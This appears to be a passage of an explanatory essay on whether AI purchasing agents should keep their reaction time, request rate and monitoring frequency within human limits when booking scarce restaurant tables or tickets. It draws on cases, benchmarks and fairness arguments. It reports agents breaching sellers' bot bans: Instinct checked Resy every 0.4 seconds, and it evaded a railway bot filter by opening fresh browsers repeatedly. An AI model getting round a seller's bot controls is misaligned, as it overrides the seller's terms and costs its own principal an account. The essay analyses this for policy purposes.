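# Whether AI purchasing agents should limit themselves to human-comparable speed

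## How AI agents came to compete with people for scarce goods

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for, books or buys things on a person's behalf. In the second half of 2026 such agents became a mass consumer product, and people soon began using them to seek scarce goods, such as tables at popular restaurants and tickets to sold-out concerts. Unlike a person, software can watch a web page all night and respond to a change within a fraction of a second. One proposed answer is a human-speed limit, a rule that an agent keep its reaction time, request rate and monitoring frequency within what a person could manage. The dispute is partly about whom an agent ought to serve and partly about matters of fact, such as whether the limit would help anybody and whether anyone could check that agents follow it.

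### Two attempts at a table

In September 2026 a venture investor asked an AI assistant named Instinct to book dinner at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a restaurant in Manhattan's West Village. The restaurant takes bookings through Resy, one of the two big American reservation sites. According to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, an Israeli report on New York's restaurants, Instinct sent Resy about 200 requests an hour, and around the times new reservations opened it also checked for a table every 0.4 seconds. The investor got no table, and he learned why only when he tried to book a different meal and found that Resy had deactivated his account. Resy later restored the account but made clear that it does not allow outside bots.

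CNN broke the story on September 23. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, quotes CNN's description of an agent looking for a table "hundreds of times every hour of the day", which fits ynet's figure of 200. The 0.4-second interval rests on ynet's account. The sources disagree on the date of the ban. Jackson puts it in August, while Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, a post by a company that sells bot detection, agrees with ynet on September. The investor's was not the only case. According to The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, sources at Resy told The Guardian that they have had to block many accounts from which bots were booking 4 Charles.

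Two hundred requests an hour is one every 18 seconds. A determined diner could keep that up through a lunch break, but hardly for a full day, which would take 4,800 requests. A check every 0.4 seconds is 150 a minute, faster than anyone reloads a page by hand.

A columnist for The New York Times had better luck in October. The column, which also ran in The Indian Express as *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, describes a two-week trial of two agents, OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. One task was to book a table at Sun Moon Studio, a 12-seat, Michelin-starred restaurant in Oakland, California. Whenever the columnist had tried to book there by hand, every slot had immediately gone to someone else. The columnist told both agents that competition was fierce and that any table would do. Both failed repeatedly, but dots then reported that it had reached the confirmation screen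 for a table in late November.

Both diners wanted a table and neither planned to resell it, yet one got a table and the other lost an account. The Oakland trial also suggests that an agent won't necessarily win, since its rivals may be just as fast and some may be agents too. The columnist hoped the agent would keep watching for a table to open, as much as react quickly when one did.

### Agents, principals and scalper bots

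A chatbot mainly answers questions, while an agent can act on what it finds because, as the same column explains, it is essentially a bot with its own computer and web browser. Fingerprint describes how this works with Instinct. When the user sends a text message, Instinct opens the site in an ordinary browser on a cloud computer and logs in with the user's credentials. If the site demands a security code, Instinct texts the user for it and types it in. It can then keep working for hours.

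In law and economics, the person an agent acts for is called its principal. In the 4 Charles case, the principal was the investor, not Spear Street Technology, the San Francisco startup that runs Instinct. The investor was penalized for the 0.4-second checks, although by these accounts he had asked only for dinner and the software set the pace.

Purchasing agents differ from scalper bots, which buy scarce goods in quantity for resale. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026) describes how people use bots and other means to take free reservations at sought-after restaurants, then sell them. One Brown University student reportedly made $70,000 by booking under aliases and fake phone numbers. Scalpers take as many tables as they can sell and put them back on sale at a higher price, whereas a diner's agent books one table, under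 the diner's name, for someone who will turn up to eat, so one diner displaces another. In both cases, the person trying to book by hand loses the table. Sellers can also find it hard to tell the two kinds of visitor apart, and Fingerprint likens an agent's visit on behalf of a real customer to that of a very fast stranger.

Automated booking also predates AI. In 2014, a free service named TableSweep scanned fully booked restaurants on OpenTable every five seconds and took the first table to come free (Fortune, 2014). By 2023, Resy was already deactivating accounts and blocking bot traffic (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). The change in 2026 is wider access. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, calls reservation bots a longstanding scourge and adds that many more people can now send an agent to watch a site around the clock. A general-purpose agent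 takes instructions in plain English and can try almost any shop or box office with a web page, whereas TableSweep only took restaurant tables on OpenTable.

### Why the price does not settle who gets the table

A good is scarce, as the term is used here, when more people want it at its price than can have it. Suppose 300 parties want one of a restaurant's ten tables on a Saturday, and booking is free. If the restaurant charged a booking fee and kept raising it, parties would drop out until only ten remained at, say, $150, which would be the market-clearing fee. At any lower fee, some parties willing to pay it would go without a table.

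Most restaurants charge nothing for reservations, and resale prices suggest how much money they forgo. Tables at Carbone or the Polo Bar in New York have fetched between $350 and $1,700 on Appointment Trader, a website where people buy and sell reservations. The site claims an average of $172 per reservation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Diners have also bid there for tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib, according to Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025). These prices show that a free reservation can be worth a good deal of money, but they come from the few keenest buyers, so they overstate the clearing price if a restaurant auctioned every seat.

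Even a business with thin margins may have reasons not to charge as much as a scarce good would fetch. Restaurants want diners to come back, and a regular who has to outbid strangers for a usual table may not. A full room with a long waiting list is also good advertising, while too high a fee risks empty seats. Restaurant workers in an OpenTable study put the cost of an unfilled table for two at about $80, according to ynet. Some owners also have moral objections. When a customer offered reservations at the Philadelphia restaurant Mawn for sale, its co-owner Rachel Lorn told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "nobody should be making money off a free reservation", and spoke of a responsibility to all the people who cannot get one. Similar reasons apply to a band that wants its ordinary fans in the hall, or to a console maker that expects to earn its money on games.

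Some restaurants do allocate tables by price. Dorsia, a membership service, charges diners between $200 and $25,000 a year for access to sought-after tables and makes them prepay a minimum on each booking, as Valinsky (2026) reports in *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down*. When price doesn't determine who gets a scarce good, booking sites usually give it to whoever completes the purchase first.

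At a box-office window, that rule rewards people who get up early and stand in line. Online, everyone can be present without leaving home when a restaurant releases a batch of tables, so a difference of seconds decides who gets one. Barmann tried to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon, just as OpenTable released the reservations, and got an error on every attempt. Within about 90 seconds, a month's worth was gone. Barmann doubts that people made all of these bookings by clicking and typing, but that is a guess. A few thousand people waiting on their phones at noon could also fill a small dining room's calendar in that time.

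When a table is worth more than it costs, whoever books it gains the difference, and under first come, first served the fastest buyer gets the table. A ballot, which draws winners at random from everyone who enters during a set period, removes the incentive to be faster than other buyers. Noah Shinn, the founder of Instinct, has used the advantage of speed as a selling point. In an interview summarised in Cadena 3's *Más del 50% de las transacciones en Instinct son viajes*, he said that many restaurants take bookings in order of arrival, without regard to special occasions, and that an agent can check a restaurant's site every five seconds.

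### Reaction time, request rate and monitoring frequency

"Speed" covers several advantages that are easy to run together.

Reaction time, the delay between a good becoming available and the buyer's first action, matters most at a release. When a well-known New York pizza maker announced a one-night event at the San Francisco restaurant A16, one would-be diner complained that they had a table for two in checkout, but everything was gone within two seconds. Barmann, who collected the complaint, does not establish who or what booked the tables. But a buyer who needs one second to notice the new tables and another to choose one has already used both seconds.

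Request rate is how many requests a buyer sends to a site in a given time. A person waiting for tickets to appear, for example, might keep reloading the page. TableSweep scans each restaurant every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, and Instinct's reported pace around release times would come to 9,000 requests if it lasted an hour. Unlike the other advantages, the request rate adds load to the seller's servers even if the buyer gets nothing.

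Monitoring frequency is how often, and for how many hours a day, a buyer checks whether something has become available. Cancelled restaurant tables are an everyday example. Mike Anthony, the executive chef of Gramercy Tavern in New York, puts cancellations and no-shows in the city's restaurants at 10% to 15% every night, according to Exame's *Por que uma mesa em restaurantes virou uma disputa bilionária nos EUA* (2026). Tables cancelled in advance become available again at unpredictable times, and about 10,000 subscribers pay a service named TableOne $129 a year to track openings as they occur.

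If a buyer checks at regular intervals and a restaurant table frees up at a random moment, the buyer learns of it after half an interval on average. That average delay is two hours for a person who looks every four hours, and two and a half seconds for an agent that looks every five seconds. Even an agent that checked only once a minute, a rate any person could match for a while, would beat almost everyone to a table that came free at three in the morning, because it could keep checking all night.

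### How many purchases agents make

Instinct is the smallest of the new services and has the most devoted following. NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) explains that it has no app and that users need an invitation and reach it by text or phone call. When the company widened access in August 2026, it gave each user five invitations to pass on, and some appeared for sale on eBay, according to Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. Its user base reportedly passed 100,000 in September. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* puts its growth at about 10% a day, a rate that doubles the number of users about every week and cannot last long.

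Muse, which is free, reached far more people. Meta launched it in September, and the Hindustan Times reported more than 10 million downloads in a little over a month, when the app was available only in the United States and Canada. ChatGPT's mobile app had 3.7 million downloads in the same length of time after its release. Meta brought Muse to Britain in November. OpenAI responded with dots, which comes with a $100-a-month ChatGPT subscription.

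A download is not a purchase, however, and published figures on AI and shopping often mix purchases in which an agent places the order with sales "influenced" by AI. An influenced sale may be one in which a shopper asked a chatbot for gift ideas and then bought a sweater in the usual way. Retail totals for Black Friday and the weeks around it tend to count influenced sales, so they are of little use for estimating how often people compete with agents for scarce goods. The OpenTable survey cited by ynet is also of little use for this. About 44% of Americans in it said they planned to make more use of AI in 2026 to find restaurants and book tables, but this measures intentions, and much of the planned use is for finding restaurants rather than booking them.

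Shinn says the purchases and bookings that Instinct carries out for its users are approaching $1 billion a year. Cadena 3 notes that he did not explain the calculation, and travel makes up more than half of the total. Americans spend about $1.5 trillion a year in restaurants alone, by Exame's figure, so even if Shinn's figure is right, one of the best-known agents handles a very small share of consumer spending. Neither Shinn's total nor the download counts show what share of Black Friday 2026 purchases agents made. Agents might complete more purchases if sellers let them in, but many block them, as Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) describes.

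Agents' share of all spending, though, is a poor measure of the pressure they put on human buyers of scarce goods. A few dozen agents trying to book at noon would be enough to put a 12-seat restaurant out of reach for people booking by hand. Counts of completed purchases also leave out failed attempts, such as Instinct's pursuit of a table at 4 Charles.

People disagree about how an agent should act when table reservations open. Some think it should compete at roughly human speed, out of fairness to people booking by hand. Others think an agent owes its principal every lawful effort and lets down the person it works for if it deliberately slows down. Still others would leave the decision to the seller, who offers the good and may set the terms on which people and agents compete for it.

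## What a human-speed limit would require

"Human speed" is too vague for an engineer to program. A working rule needs a minimum delay before the agent acts, a cap on the requests it sends in a short period, and limits on how many times an hour it checks and how many hours a day it keeps checking. The numbers matter because a limit far above the agent's actual pace changes nothing, while one far below it may make the agent useless.

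### The rule in a form an engineer could build

The settings in this table are illustrative. They bring an agent trying to get a restaurant reservation close to the speed of a competent person at a desktop computer.

| What the rule limits | What the agent's software does | Illustrative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Waits before its first click on a new table, and before each later click | 2.5 seconds |
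| Request rate | Counts page loads over a rolling minute and holds back any extra ones | 10 a minute |
| Monitoring frequency | Counts separate checks for the same table, and stops for the night | 6 an hour, 16 hours a day |

The agent's maker could enforce all of this in the software that passes the model's clicks to the browser. That software would delay any click that came too early, so the limit would not depend on the model following an instruction.

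A cap on checks needs a short window as well as a long one. An agent limited only to 60 checks an hour could make them all at 0.4-second intervals in the 24 seconds after noon, just when the tables are being booked. The hourly cap would also have to be lifted for the few minutes of an announced release, when people reload the page constantly, leaving the cap on page loads to limit the agent.

How much the rule restricts an agent depends on how the rule's terms are defined. The rule should count page loads rather than requests, because opening one web page can trigger dozens of smaller requests for images and scripts. For a cancelled restaurant table, the minimum delay has to start when the agent first sees the opening, because an agent that checks every ten minutes can't know when the diner cancelled. The rule must also count per principal rather than per browser session. In *The Tatkal test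 for AI agent Instinct*, Kawale (2026) had the agent buy an Indian train ticket, and it went through 22 browser sessions in one morning, so a per-session cap would have given it 22 times the allowance.

Pooling is harder to rule out. Suppose 600 people ask one company's agents to watch the same restaurant, and each agent checks once every ten minutes. If the company spaces those checks evenly and shares the results, it checks the page every second, and all 600 agents learn of a free table almost at once, even though each has kept to its cap. To prevent this, the rule would have to forbid sharing results or count all the company's checks together.

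The agent also has to know when it is competing for a scarce good. Resy's chief executive, Pablo Rivero, says reservation scalping affects fewer than 2% of restaurants on the platform, according to Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. Slowing an agent down would protect nobody at a half-empty restaurant. An announced release time or a "fully booked" page is a reasonable sign of scarcity, and a seller could also state directly that a good is scarce.

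### Published rules that come close

No one appears to have published a rule that combines all three limits and ties them to human ability. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It proposes that websites post a small file listing what visiting agents may do. For any button or form, a site could limit how often agents use it, how many actions they take at once and at what times of day, or it could require a person to confirm. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may click a "Post" button ten times an hour. A restaurant could similarly cap clicks on "Reserve" and keep agents off the page overnight.

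But each site would pick its own numbers without reference to what a person could manage, and Marro and colleagues do not list a minimum reaction time among the options. They are concerned about volume, because one automated form submission does no harm but hundreds a second may overwhelm a server.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar file, and its example allows a personal agent 100,000 tokens a day. A token is the unit in which language models read text, often a short word or part of one. If a booking page were 2,000 tokens long, the agent could load it 50 times a day, or about once every 29 minutes, which many people could match. However, the example sets no limit for agents with a subscription, so the cap would restrict only some of the competitors.

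*The rate limit you set for humans* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post about software services, argues that older request limits worked because a human action lay behind every request. Traffic and, roughly, the customer's bill both grew with the number of people the customer employed. On this account, fairness was a side effect of callers being slow, and agents remove it. Rivero uses human speed as a cruder test. "There's no way that a human can make 100 reservations within two seconds," he told Fox Business, and Resy cancels accounts that do so. That test catches scalper bots, but Instinct's 200 requests an hour for a single table would easily pass it.

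### Speed caps on game-playing AI

The best-known minimum reaction times come from video games. In 2018 and 2019, two companies built AI systems to play fast games against professionals, and both slowed their systems down.

DeepMind's AI system AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands dozens of units at once. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each. Its software limited it to a rate of 600 actions a minute over any five seconds and 300 over a full minute. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react to what it observed.

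OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota 2, reacted in 80 milliseconds until OpenAI raised its reaction time to 200 milliseconds before a public match in August 2018. OpenAI saw no sign that this changed how the system played, and attributed its strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions.

Even with the caps, critics argued that the contests were unfair because AlphaStar's modest average speed hid short bursts in battle when it clicked faster and more precisely than any person could. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human player had to move a camera. DeepMind then gave it a camera and a tighter cap of 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting repeats. That version still ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

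*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan et al., 2019) reviews claims of this kind and argues that speed is only one of the ways the two sides differ. They also differ in perception and experience. By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, and a cap on actions does not reduce that experience.

The dispute over averages also applies to purchasing agents, since one that averages 200 requests an hour can still check every 0.4 seconds when it matters. Unlike the professionals, who had agreed to play a machine under known rules, a diner reloading a page at noon hasn't agreed to any such contest and can't tell who the rivals are.

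### Early conduct rules for web robots

Limits on request rates are older still. O'Reilly's *Robot Etiquette* recounts that in 1993 Martijn Koster, a pioneering writer of web robots, published guidelines for these programs, which fetch pages automatically, for a search engine for example. He urged writers to make their robots slow, saying that one page a minute was far better than one a second, and one every five minutes was better still. David Eichmann's *Ethical Web Agents* (1994) also called for moderation, with a pace suited to the capacity of the server and of the network between it and the robot.

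Some website owners later added a "crawl delay", a minimum number of seconds between requests, to robots.txt, the file that lists the pages robots should not visit. Marro and colleagues note that robots don't always support this delay. Large search engines have mostly complied with robots.txt as a whole, but programs that scrape sites for data often have not. Marro and colleagues conclude that such files work when site owners and robot operators already have compatible interests.

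The early rules for web robots mostly don't carry over to scarce goods. A search robot that waits a minute between pages gets the same pages slightly later, but a purchasing agent that waits a minute may lose the restaurant table it was trying to book. The rules were also meant to spare the server, not to give other visitors a fair chance. An agent that kept to Koster's slowest pace, one page every five minutes, would make 288 checks in 24 hours, which is a negligible load for a server but more than almost any human diner could manage.

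### How fast people react and check out

The simplest measure of human quickness is the time it takes to press a button when something appears. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 New Zealand adults press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye flashed on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Age made little difference, with averages of 218 milliseconds for the youngest group (18 to 24) and 239 for the oldest (59 to 65). Other recent large studies found times from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that slow equipment explains part of the gap.

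A buyer has to choose as well as react. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* reports average response times of 556 and 728 milliseconds in two large studies in which people chose among four responses. These times exclude moving the mouse and completing the purchase.

The keystroke-level model gives a usable estimate for the whole checkout. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published it in 1983 to predict how long a practised user would need for a routine computer task. The analyst lists every small action and adds up standard times from experiments. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) allows 1.2 seconds for a moment of routine thought (such as finding a button on the screen), 1.1 seconds for pointing at the button with a mouse, and 0.2 seconds for a click.

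Suppose the diner has logged in, the site has a payment card on file, and new tables have just appeared. The diner picks a time and clicks on it, finds the "Reserve" button and clicks, then glances over the details and clicks "Confirm". Each of these takes one thought, one movement and one click:

3 × (1.2 + 1.1 + 0.2) = 7.5 seconds, plus whatever time the pages take to load.

DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* allows 1.35 seconds for a thought instead of 1.2, which brings the total to just under 8 seconds. If the site also requires the three-digit code from the back of the card, the diner has to recall it, click the box, move a hand to the keyboard, type the code and move the hand back. That adds about 4 seconds by Kieras's figures.

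Practice cuts the total to 5.1 seconds, because a diner who has rehearsed knows where the buttons will be and needs to think only about which table to take. A diner who will accept any table, and has already placed the pointer where the first one will appear, needs only a simple reaction, two mouse movements and three clicks, which take about 3 seconds. These constants are all for a mouse and keyboard, and a thumb on a phone may be quicker.

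Measured times suggest that the estimate is about right. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded a person doing 2,910 small tasks on web pages, such as filtering a table or choosing a date. The average task took 4.8 seconds and 2.7 steps, or about 1.8 seconds a step, so three steps would take a little over 5 seconds. The person did every task twice and the researchers kept the shorter recording, so this is a practised pace.

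### How fast current agents click

When an agent works through a browser, the model receives a picture of the screen, decides what to do, sends a click or some typing, and gets a new picture. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed this cycle on 50 tasks from a standard desktop benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, was one of the fastest accurate models tested. It scored about 91% and took 89.5 seconds per task, in about six cycles of some 15 seconds each. The human reference score on the benchmark is 72.4%, so current agents are right more often than people, but they aren't quick.

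The model's own work takes up most of the 15 seconds. Carrying out an action and returning a screenshot usually takes 2 to 3 seconds. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut that to 28 milliseconds or less, the average task time rose to 99 seconds. In one case, the agent received a screenshot taken before a window had opened and did not request another for 5.8 seconds.

The web tasks that Guan and colleagues used are closer to a booking form, and a person was timed on the same tasks. The fastest combination of model and software took 3.7 times as long as the person. On a harder set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67.4 seconds for each task it completed, compared with 7.1 for the person. Better models have appeared since, but a model would have to be several times faster than those tested to match the person.

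Agents also take more steps than people, between 1.5 and 3.3 times as many on simple tasks, according to *UI-CUBE* (2025). But they are clearly getting faster. As recently as June 2025, *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) described agents that took tens of minutes over tasks a person could finish in a few.

Kawale's train ticket shows the same slowness in a real sale. Tatkal tickets, which Indian Railways sells for short-notice travel, become available at 10 a.m. on the day before the journey. The railway's bot filter first kept Instinct out for 11 minutes, rejecting it 30 times as it opened a fresh browser every 30 seconds and tried again. Instinct then took four and a half minutes to get from login to the payment page, which Kawale had hoped would take two. It found no seats on the preferred train, switched to another with 12 tickets left, and had a confirmed berth 21 minutes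 after sales opened. Any competent person could have clicked through the pages faster. Instinct got the berth because it kept trying and was lucky that the second train had not sold out.

### Scripts, batches and the cost of looking

DataDome, which sells bot protection, gives an agent's request speed as milliseconds and a human shopper's as seconds per action in *How “Buy For Me” AI Agents Are Locking Up Inventory*, but cites no measurements. The timed studies contradict this for agents that click through pages, but it could well be true of agents that use a script, a short program that sends requests straight to the seller's server without displaying the page or consulting the model. Many agents can write such a program themselves. Instinct's reported checks every 0.4 seconds almost certainly came from a script, because they are far too fast for a cycle in which the picture alone takes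 2 to 3 seconds.

Batching lets a model send several actions in one response. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, it cut the average task time from 183 seconds to 127 on GPT-6 Astra's highest tested setting. An agent that already knew a booking page could plan three clicks in advance and send them together, so the minimum delay should apply before every click, not only the first.

Cost is another reason to expect agents to use scripts. Among the accurate models that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was cheap at $0.11 per desktop task. If checking a booking page once costs a tenth of that, checking every 18 seconds, or 4,800 times a day, would cost about $53 a day. A $100 monthly subscription would not cover two days. A script can make the same checks for almost nothing, so an agent that watches constantly will tend to run a script and use the model when a table appears.

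A minimum delay of 2.5 seconds would restrain scripts and batches, but it would hardly affect an agent that clicks one step at a time, because such an agent is already slower than that. A cap on monitoring would restrain every kind of agent, and monitoring accounts for most of their present advantage over people.

### The odds of seeing a table first

A cancelled restaurant reservation illustrates the advantage of constant watching. Suppose the table becomes free at a random moment, the agent checks every *a* seconds, and one person checks every *h* seconds, where *a* is no greater than *h*. They time their checks independently, and whoever looks first after the cancellation gets the table.

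The agent's wait until its next check is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *a*, and the person's anything from 0 to *h*. If the agent's wait happens to be *x* seconds, the chance that the person looks sooner is *x*/*h*. On average *x* is *a*/2, so the person comes first with probability *a*/(2*h*), and

P(agent first) = 1 − *a*/(2*h*).

Instinct reportedly makes 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds, so *a* = 18. For a keen diner who looks every ten minutes, *h* = 600. The agent therefore comes first with probability 1 − 18/1,200, or 98.5%.

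More people improve the human side's odds. With *n* of them, each checking every *h* seconds at unrelated times, the agent wins only if all *n* have longer to wait than it does. For a given *x*, the chance of that is (1 − *x*/*h*)^*n*. Averaging over every *x* from 0 to *a* gives

P(agent first) = *h* / ((*n* + 1)*a*) × [1 − (1 − *a*/*h*)^(*n* + 1)].

For 50 people, the fraction in front is 600/(51 × 18), or 0.654, and the bracket is 1 − 0.97^51, or 0.788, so the agent's chance is 51.5%. The contest is nearly even because the agent waits 9 seconds on average and the quickest of the 50 people waits about 12. If the agent checked only as often as the people did, *a* would equal *h*, the bracket would be 1, and the formula would reduce to 1/(*n* + 1), giving the agent a 2% chance, the same as each of the 50 people.

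The argument so far ignores checkout time, which puts an agent that clicks at a disadvantage. If the agent needs *L* seconds more than a person to secure the table after seeing it, *x* + *L* replaces *x* in the argument. The agent's chance of getting the table against one person is then 1 − (*L* + *a*/2)/*h*, as long as *L* + *a* is no greater than *h*.

Some sites hold a table for whoever clicks on it first. An agent's round takes 15 seconds and a person's click takes 2.5, so *L* is about 13 seconds. Other sites don't hold a table until the booking is complete. If a checkout takes an agent as long as an average desktop task, 89.5 seconds, and a person makes the three clicks in 7.5, *L* is 82 seconds. That is probably too high, because an agent may need fewer than six rounds for three clicks.

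| Extra time the agent needs | Chance against one person | Chance against 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| None (a script) | 98.5% | 51.5% |
| 13 seconds | 96.3% | 17% |
| 82 seconds | 84.8% | 0.03% |

Frequent checks more than make up for an agent's slow clicking when it has a single rival, but against a crowd, only a scripted agent keeps its advantage. However, a crowd of 50 rivals checking every ten minutes occurs mostly during the day, and at night the agent may have one rival or none.

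### What today's products impose

The agent's maker largely controls how often it checks. Instinct's checking interval seems to have no fixed minimum, since its reported attempts have been 0.4 to 30 seconds apart.

Major chatbots have offered scheduled tasks since 2025. At launch, both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini limited each user to ten active tasks. That limit restricts how many things a person can have an assistant watch, but not how often the assistant checks each one.

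A long enough minimum interval would make a large difference. When the agent checks less often than the person, the two swap places in the formula, and the agent comes first with probability *h*/(2*a*). An agent that could check only once an hour would beat our ten-minute diner 8.3% of the time. Whether its maker chose that restriction for fairness or just to save on computing, it would give human diners a better chance than a limit set at the pace of the people who check most often.

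### Which human sets the standard

For reaction time, it hardly matters which person's speed sets the limit. In the study by Woods and colleagues, the average was 231 milliseconds and the standard deviation between people was 27, so someone two standard deviations faster than average would respond in about 177 milliseconds. That difference is negligible for an agent that needs 15 seconds to look and click. Checkout times vary more, from about 3 seconds for the best-prepared buyer to 7.5 for an ordinary one.

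Monitoring habits vary widely. One diner checks the page twice a day, and another reloads it every minute for all 16 waking hours, for a total of 960 checks, or 480 times as many. Both are human, so a rule that said only "human speed" would not specify how often an agent may check, which is the most important number in the rule.

The median diner probably checks for a table a few times and gives up. An agent held to that pace would save its user some typing but would rarely find a cancelled table, and few people would pay for it. A limit based on the fastest human fits the proposal's wording better, because the proposal refers to what a person *could* manage, not what people usually do. But a person can keep up that pace only in bursts, while an agent could keep it up all day for every user. People booking by hand would then compete with thousands of agents, each checking as persistently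 as the most devoted fan.

No one can watch a booking page around the clock, though a couple taking turns or a diner rich enough to hire staff can come close. The cap on hours exists for this reason, and it has a large effect even when the agent is no faster than a person. Suppose tables come free evenly through the day and night, and an agent and a person both check every ten minutes. If the person sleeps for eight hours and the agent keeps checking, the agent gets every table that comes free in those eight hours and half of the rest, which is two-thirds of the total. If the person can check for only two hours a day, the agent's share rises to 96%.

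Even under a 16-hour cap, an agent could take its eight hours off when cancellations are rarest. Requiring the break to fall during the principal's own night would prevent this. The limit on clicking and typing, however, makes more sense as a single figure for everyone. Kieras puts an expert typist at 0.12 seconds a key and someone unfamiliar with a keyboard at 1.2 seconds. If each agent had to match its own principal, the people who gain most from having an agent would get the slowest ones.

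## The case for restraint: fairness to human buyers

Slowing an agent down can lose its user a restaurant table, so it needs a justification. The usual one is fairness to people who book by hand. Their complaint must be about how others got the tables, not just that they missed out themselves, because most people who want a scarce table go without one whatever tools the winners use.

### The argument from effort

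The complaint is most persuasive when it starts from the reason people put up with first come, first served at all.

1. A table that costs less than it is worth is a small windfall, and those who miss it may ask why someone else got it.
2. Under first come, first served, there is an acceptable answer. The winner made an effort that anyone could have made, such as getting up early, standing in line or reloading a page.
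3. The effort is tiresome, so people mostly make it for things they really want, and the goods tend to go to keen buyers.
4. An agent's principal types a sentence and goes to bed. The agent then beats people who did make the effort, at a pace they could not have matched however hard they tried.
5. The agent has kept to the letter of the rule, but the losers no longer have the answer that made the rule acceptable. The agent should therefore compete at a pace that people can match.

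A foot race is a fair comparison. If the written rules award the prize to whoever crosses the line first, a cyclist who enters hasn't broken them. The organisers didn't mention bicycles because they assumed everyone would run.

The conclusion is weak because an agent that checks every ten minutes requires no more effort from its principal than one that checks every 18 seconds. If the winner's effort is what matters, a slow agent is as objectionable as a fast one, and so is a human secretary who books for an employer.

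A defender of the limit can fall back on a narrower claim, that even buyers who lose out are entitled to a real chance of winning. This claim supports a speed limit, because an agent that checks for cancelled tables only as often as its human rivals has no better chance of getting one than each of them does. But a defender who relies on it gives up the idea that tables should go to the keenest buyers. Someone booking by hand can pursue one or two tables at a time, while someone using an agent can just as easily ask for a table at twenty restaurants, including some they barely care about. As a result, even slow agents would add rivals for each table.

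### Whether a fast agent jumps the queue

People often complain that fast purchasing agents jump the queue. *Queue‐jumping arguments* (2024), a philosophy article, examines arguments that condemn something by likening it to queue-jumping. Their targets include private education and private health care, but also refugee resettlement and accommodations for learning disabilities. Because people use the analogy against such different things, it needs checking in each case. It holds only if there is a queue and somebody has a place in it.

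A booking page often fails that test because, when a diner cancels, nobody is next in line for the table. Under the site's rule, a person who has checked forty times has no better claim to it than someone who checks for the first time at the right moment.

In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum (2020) explain why queue-jumping is wrong, and their explanation doesn't assume that waiting gives anyone a right to a good. They rely on John Rawls's principle of fair play, which says that people who benefit when others follow the rules of a shared practice must do their own part. Everyone in line at a ticket machine gives up going straight to the front, and in return nobody has to fight through a crowd. Someone who cuts in benefits from the order that the others maintain and makes them wait longer. John and Millum add that a queue-jumper wrongs the others even if the attempt fails. On that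 view, if Instinct's checks every 0.4 seconds at 4 Charles Prime Rib were unfair, they were unfair even though the investor failed to get a table.

The duty, however, is to follow the rules that people actually have. A shopper with two items who pushes ahead of a full cart causes outrage, but can use the express checkout to much the same effect without upsetting anyone. John and Millum also contrast British bus stops, where whoever arrives first boards first, with many American ones, where nobody expects this. Purchasing agents are too new for any such custom to have formed. If a site such as Resy forbids bots, an agent that ignores the ban clearly violates fair play, at any speed. If a site has no rule about agents, the duty alone doesn't settle the matter.

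Psychologists have studied how people treat intruders in real lines. Leon Mann's *Queue Culture* (1969) described overnight lines for football tickets in Melbourne as small social systems, with their own rules on pushing in, holding a place and leaving for a while. In an experiment that Stanley Milgram and colleagues published in 1986, an assistant entered a line between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" and faced forward. The assistant left after a minute, or as soon as someone objected. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, people physically ejected the intruder only 10% of the time, and about half the time nobody reacted, even with a dirty look.

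Most lines hold despite this weak enforcement. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) treats this as a puzzle, because theories of informal rules usually rely on close-knit groups whose members can punish one another, and people in a line are mostly strangers. Lines may hold partly because few people are willing to push in while others watch. A booking site has no onlookers, the diner who loses sees only that the table has gone, and software feels no embarrassment. That inhibition will therefore be missing unless an agent's maker builds in a substitute or the seller imposes one.

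People can resent queue-jumpers even when they don't lose a place themselves. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans in overnight lines for good concert spots how they would react to various intrusions. According to the British Psychological Society, the fans said they would be as upset by someone pushing in behind them as in front, and a second survey, of 206 fans in Atlanta, had the same result. The researchers suspected that fans also feared any breach might lead to chaos. Diners may likewise object to fast agents even at restaurants where they would never have got a table. But the fans had spent hours in a visible line, so their answers are only a rough guide to how people feel about a booking page.

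### Public views of queues, lotteries and auctions

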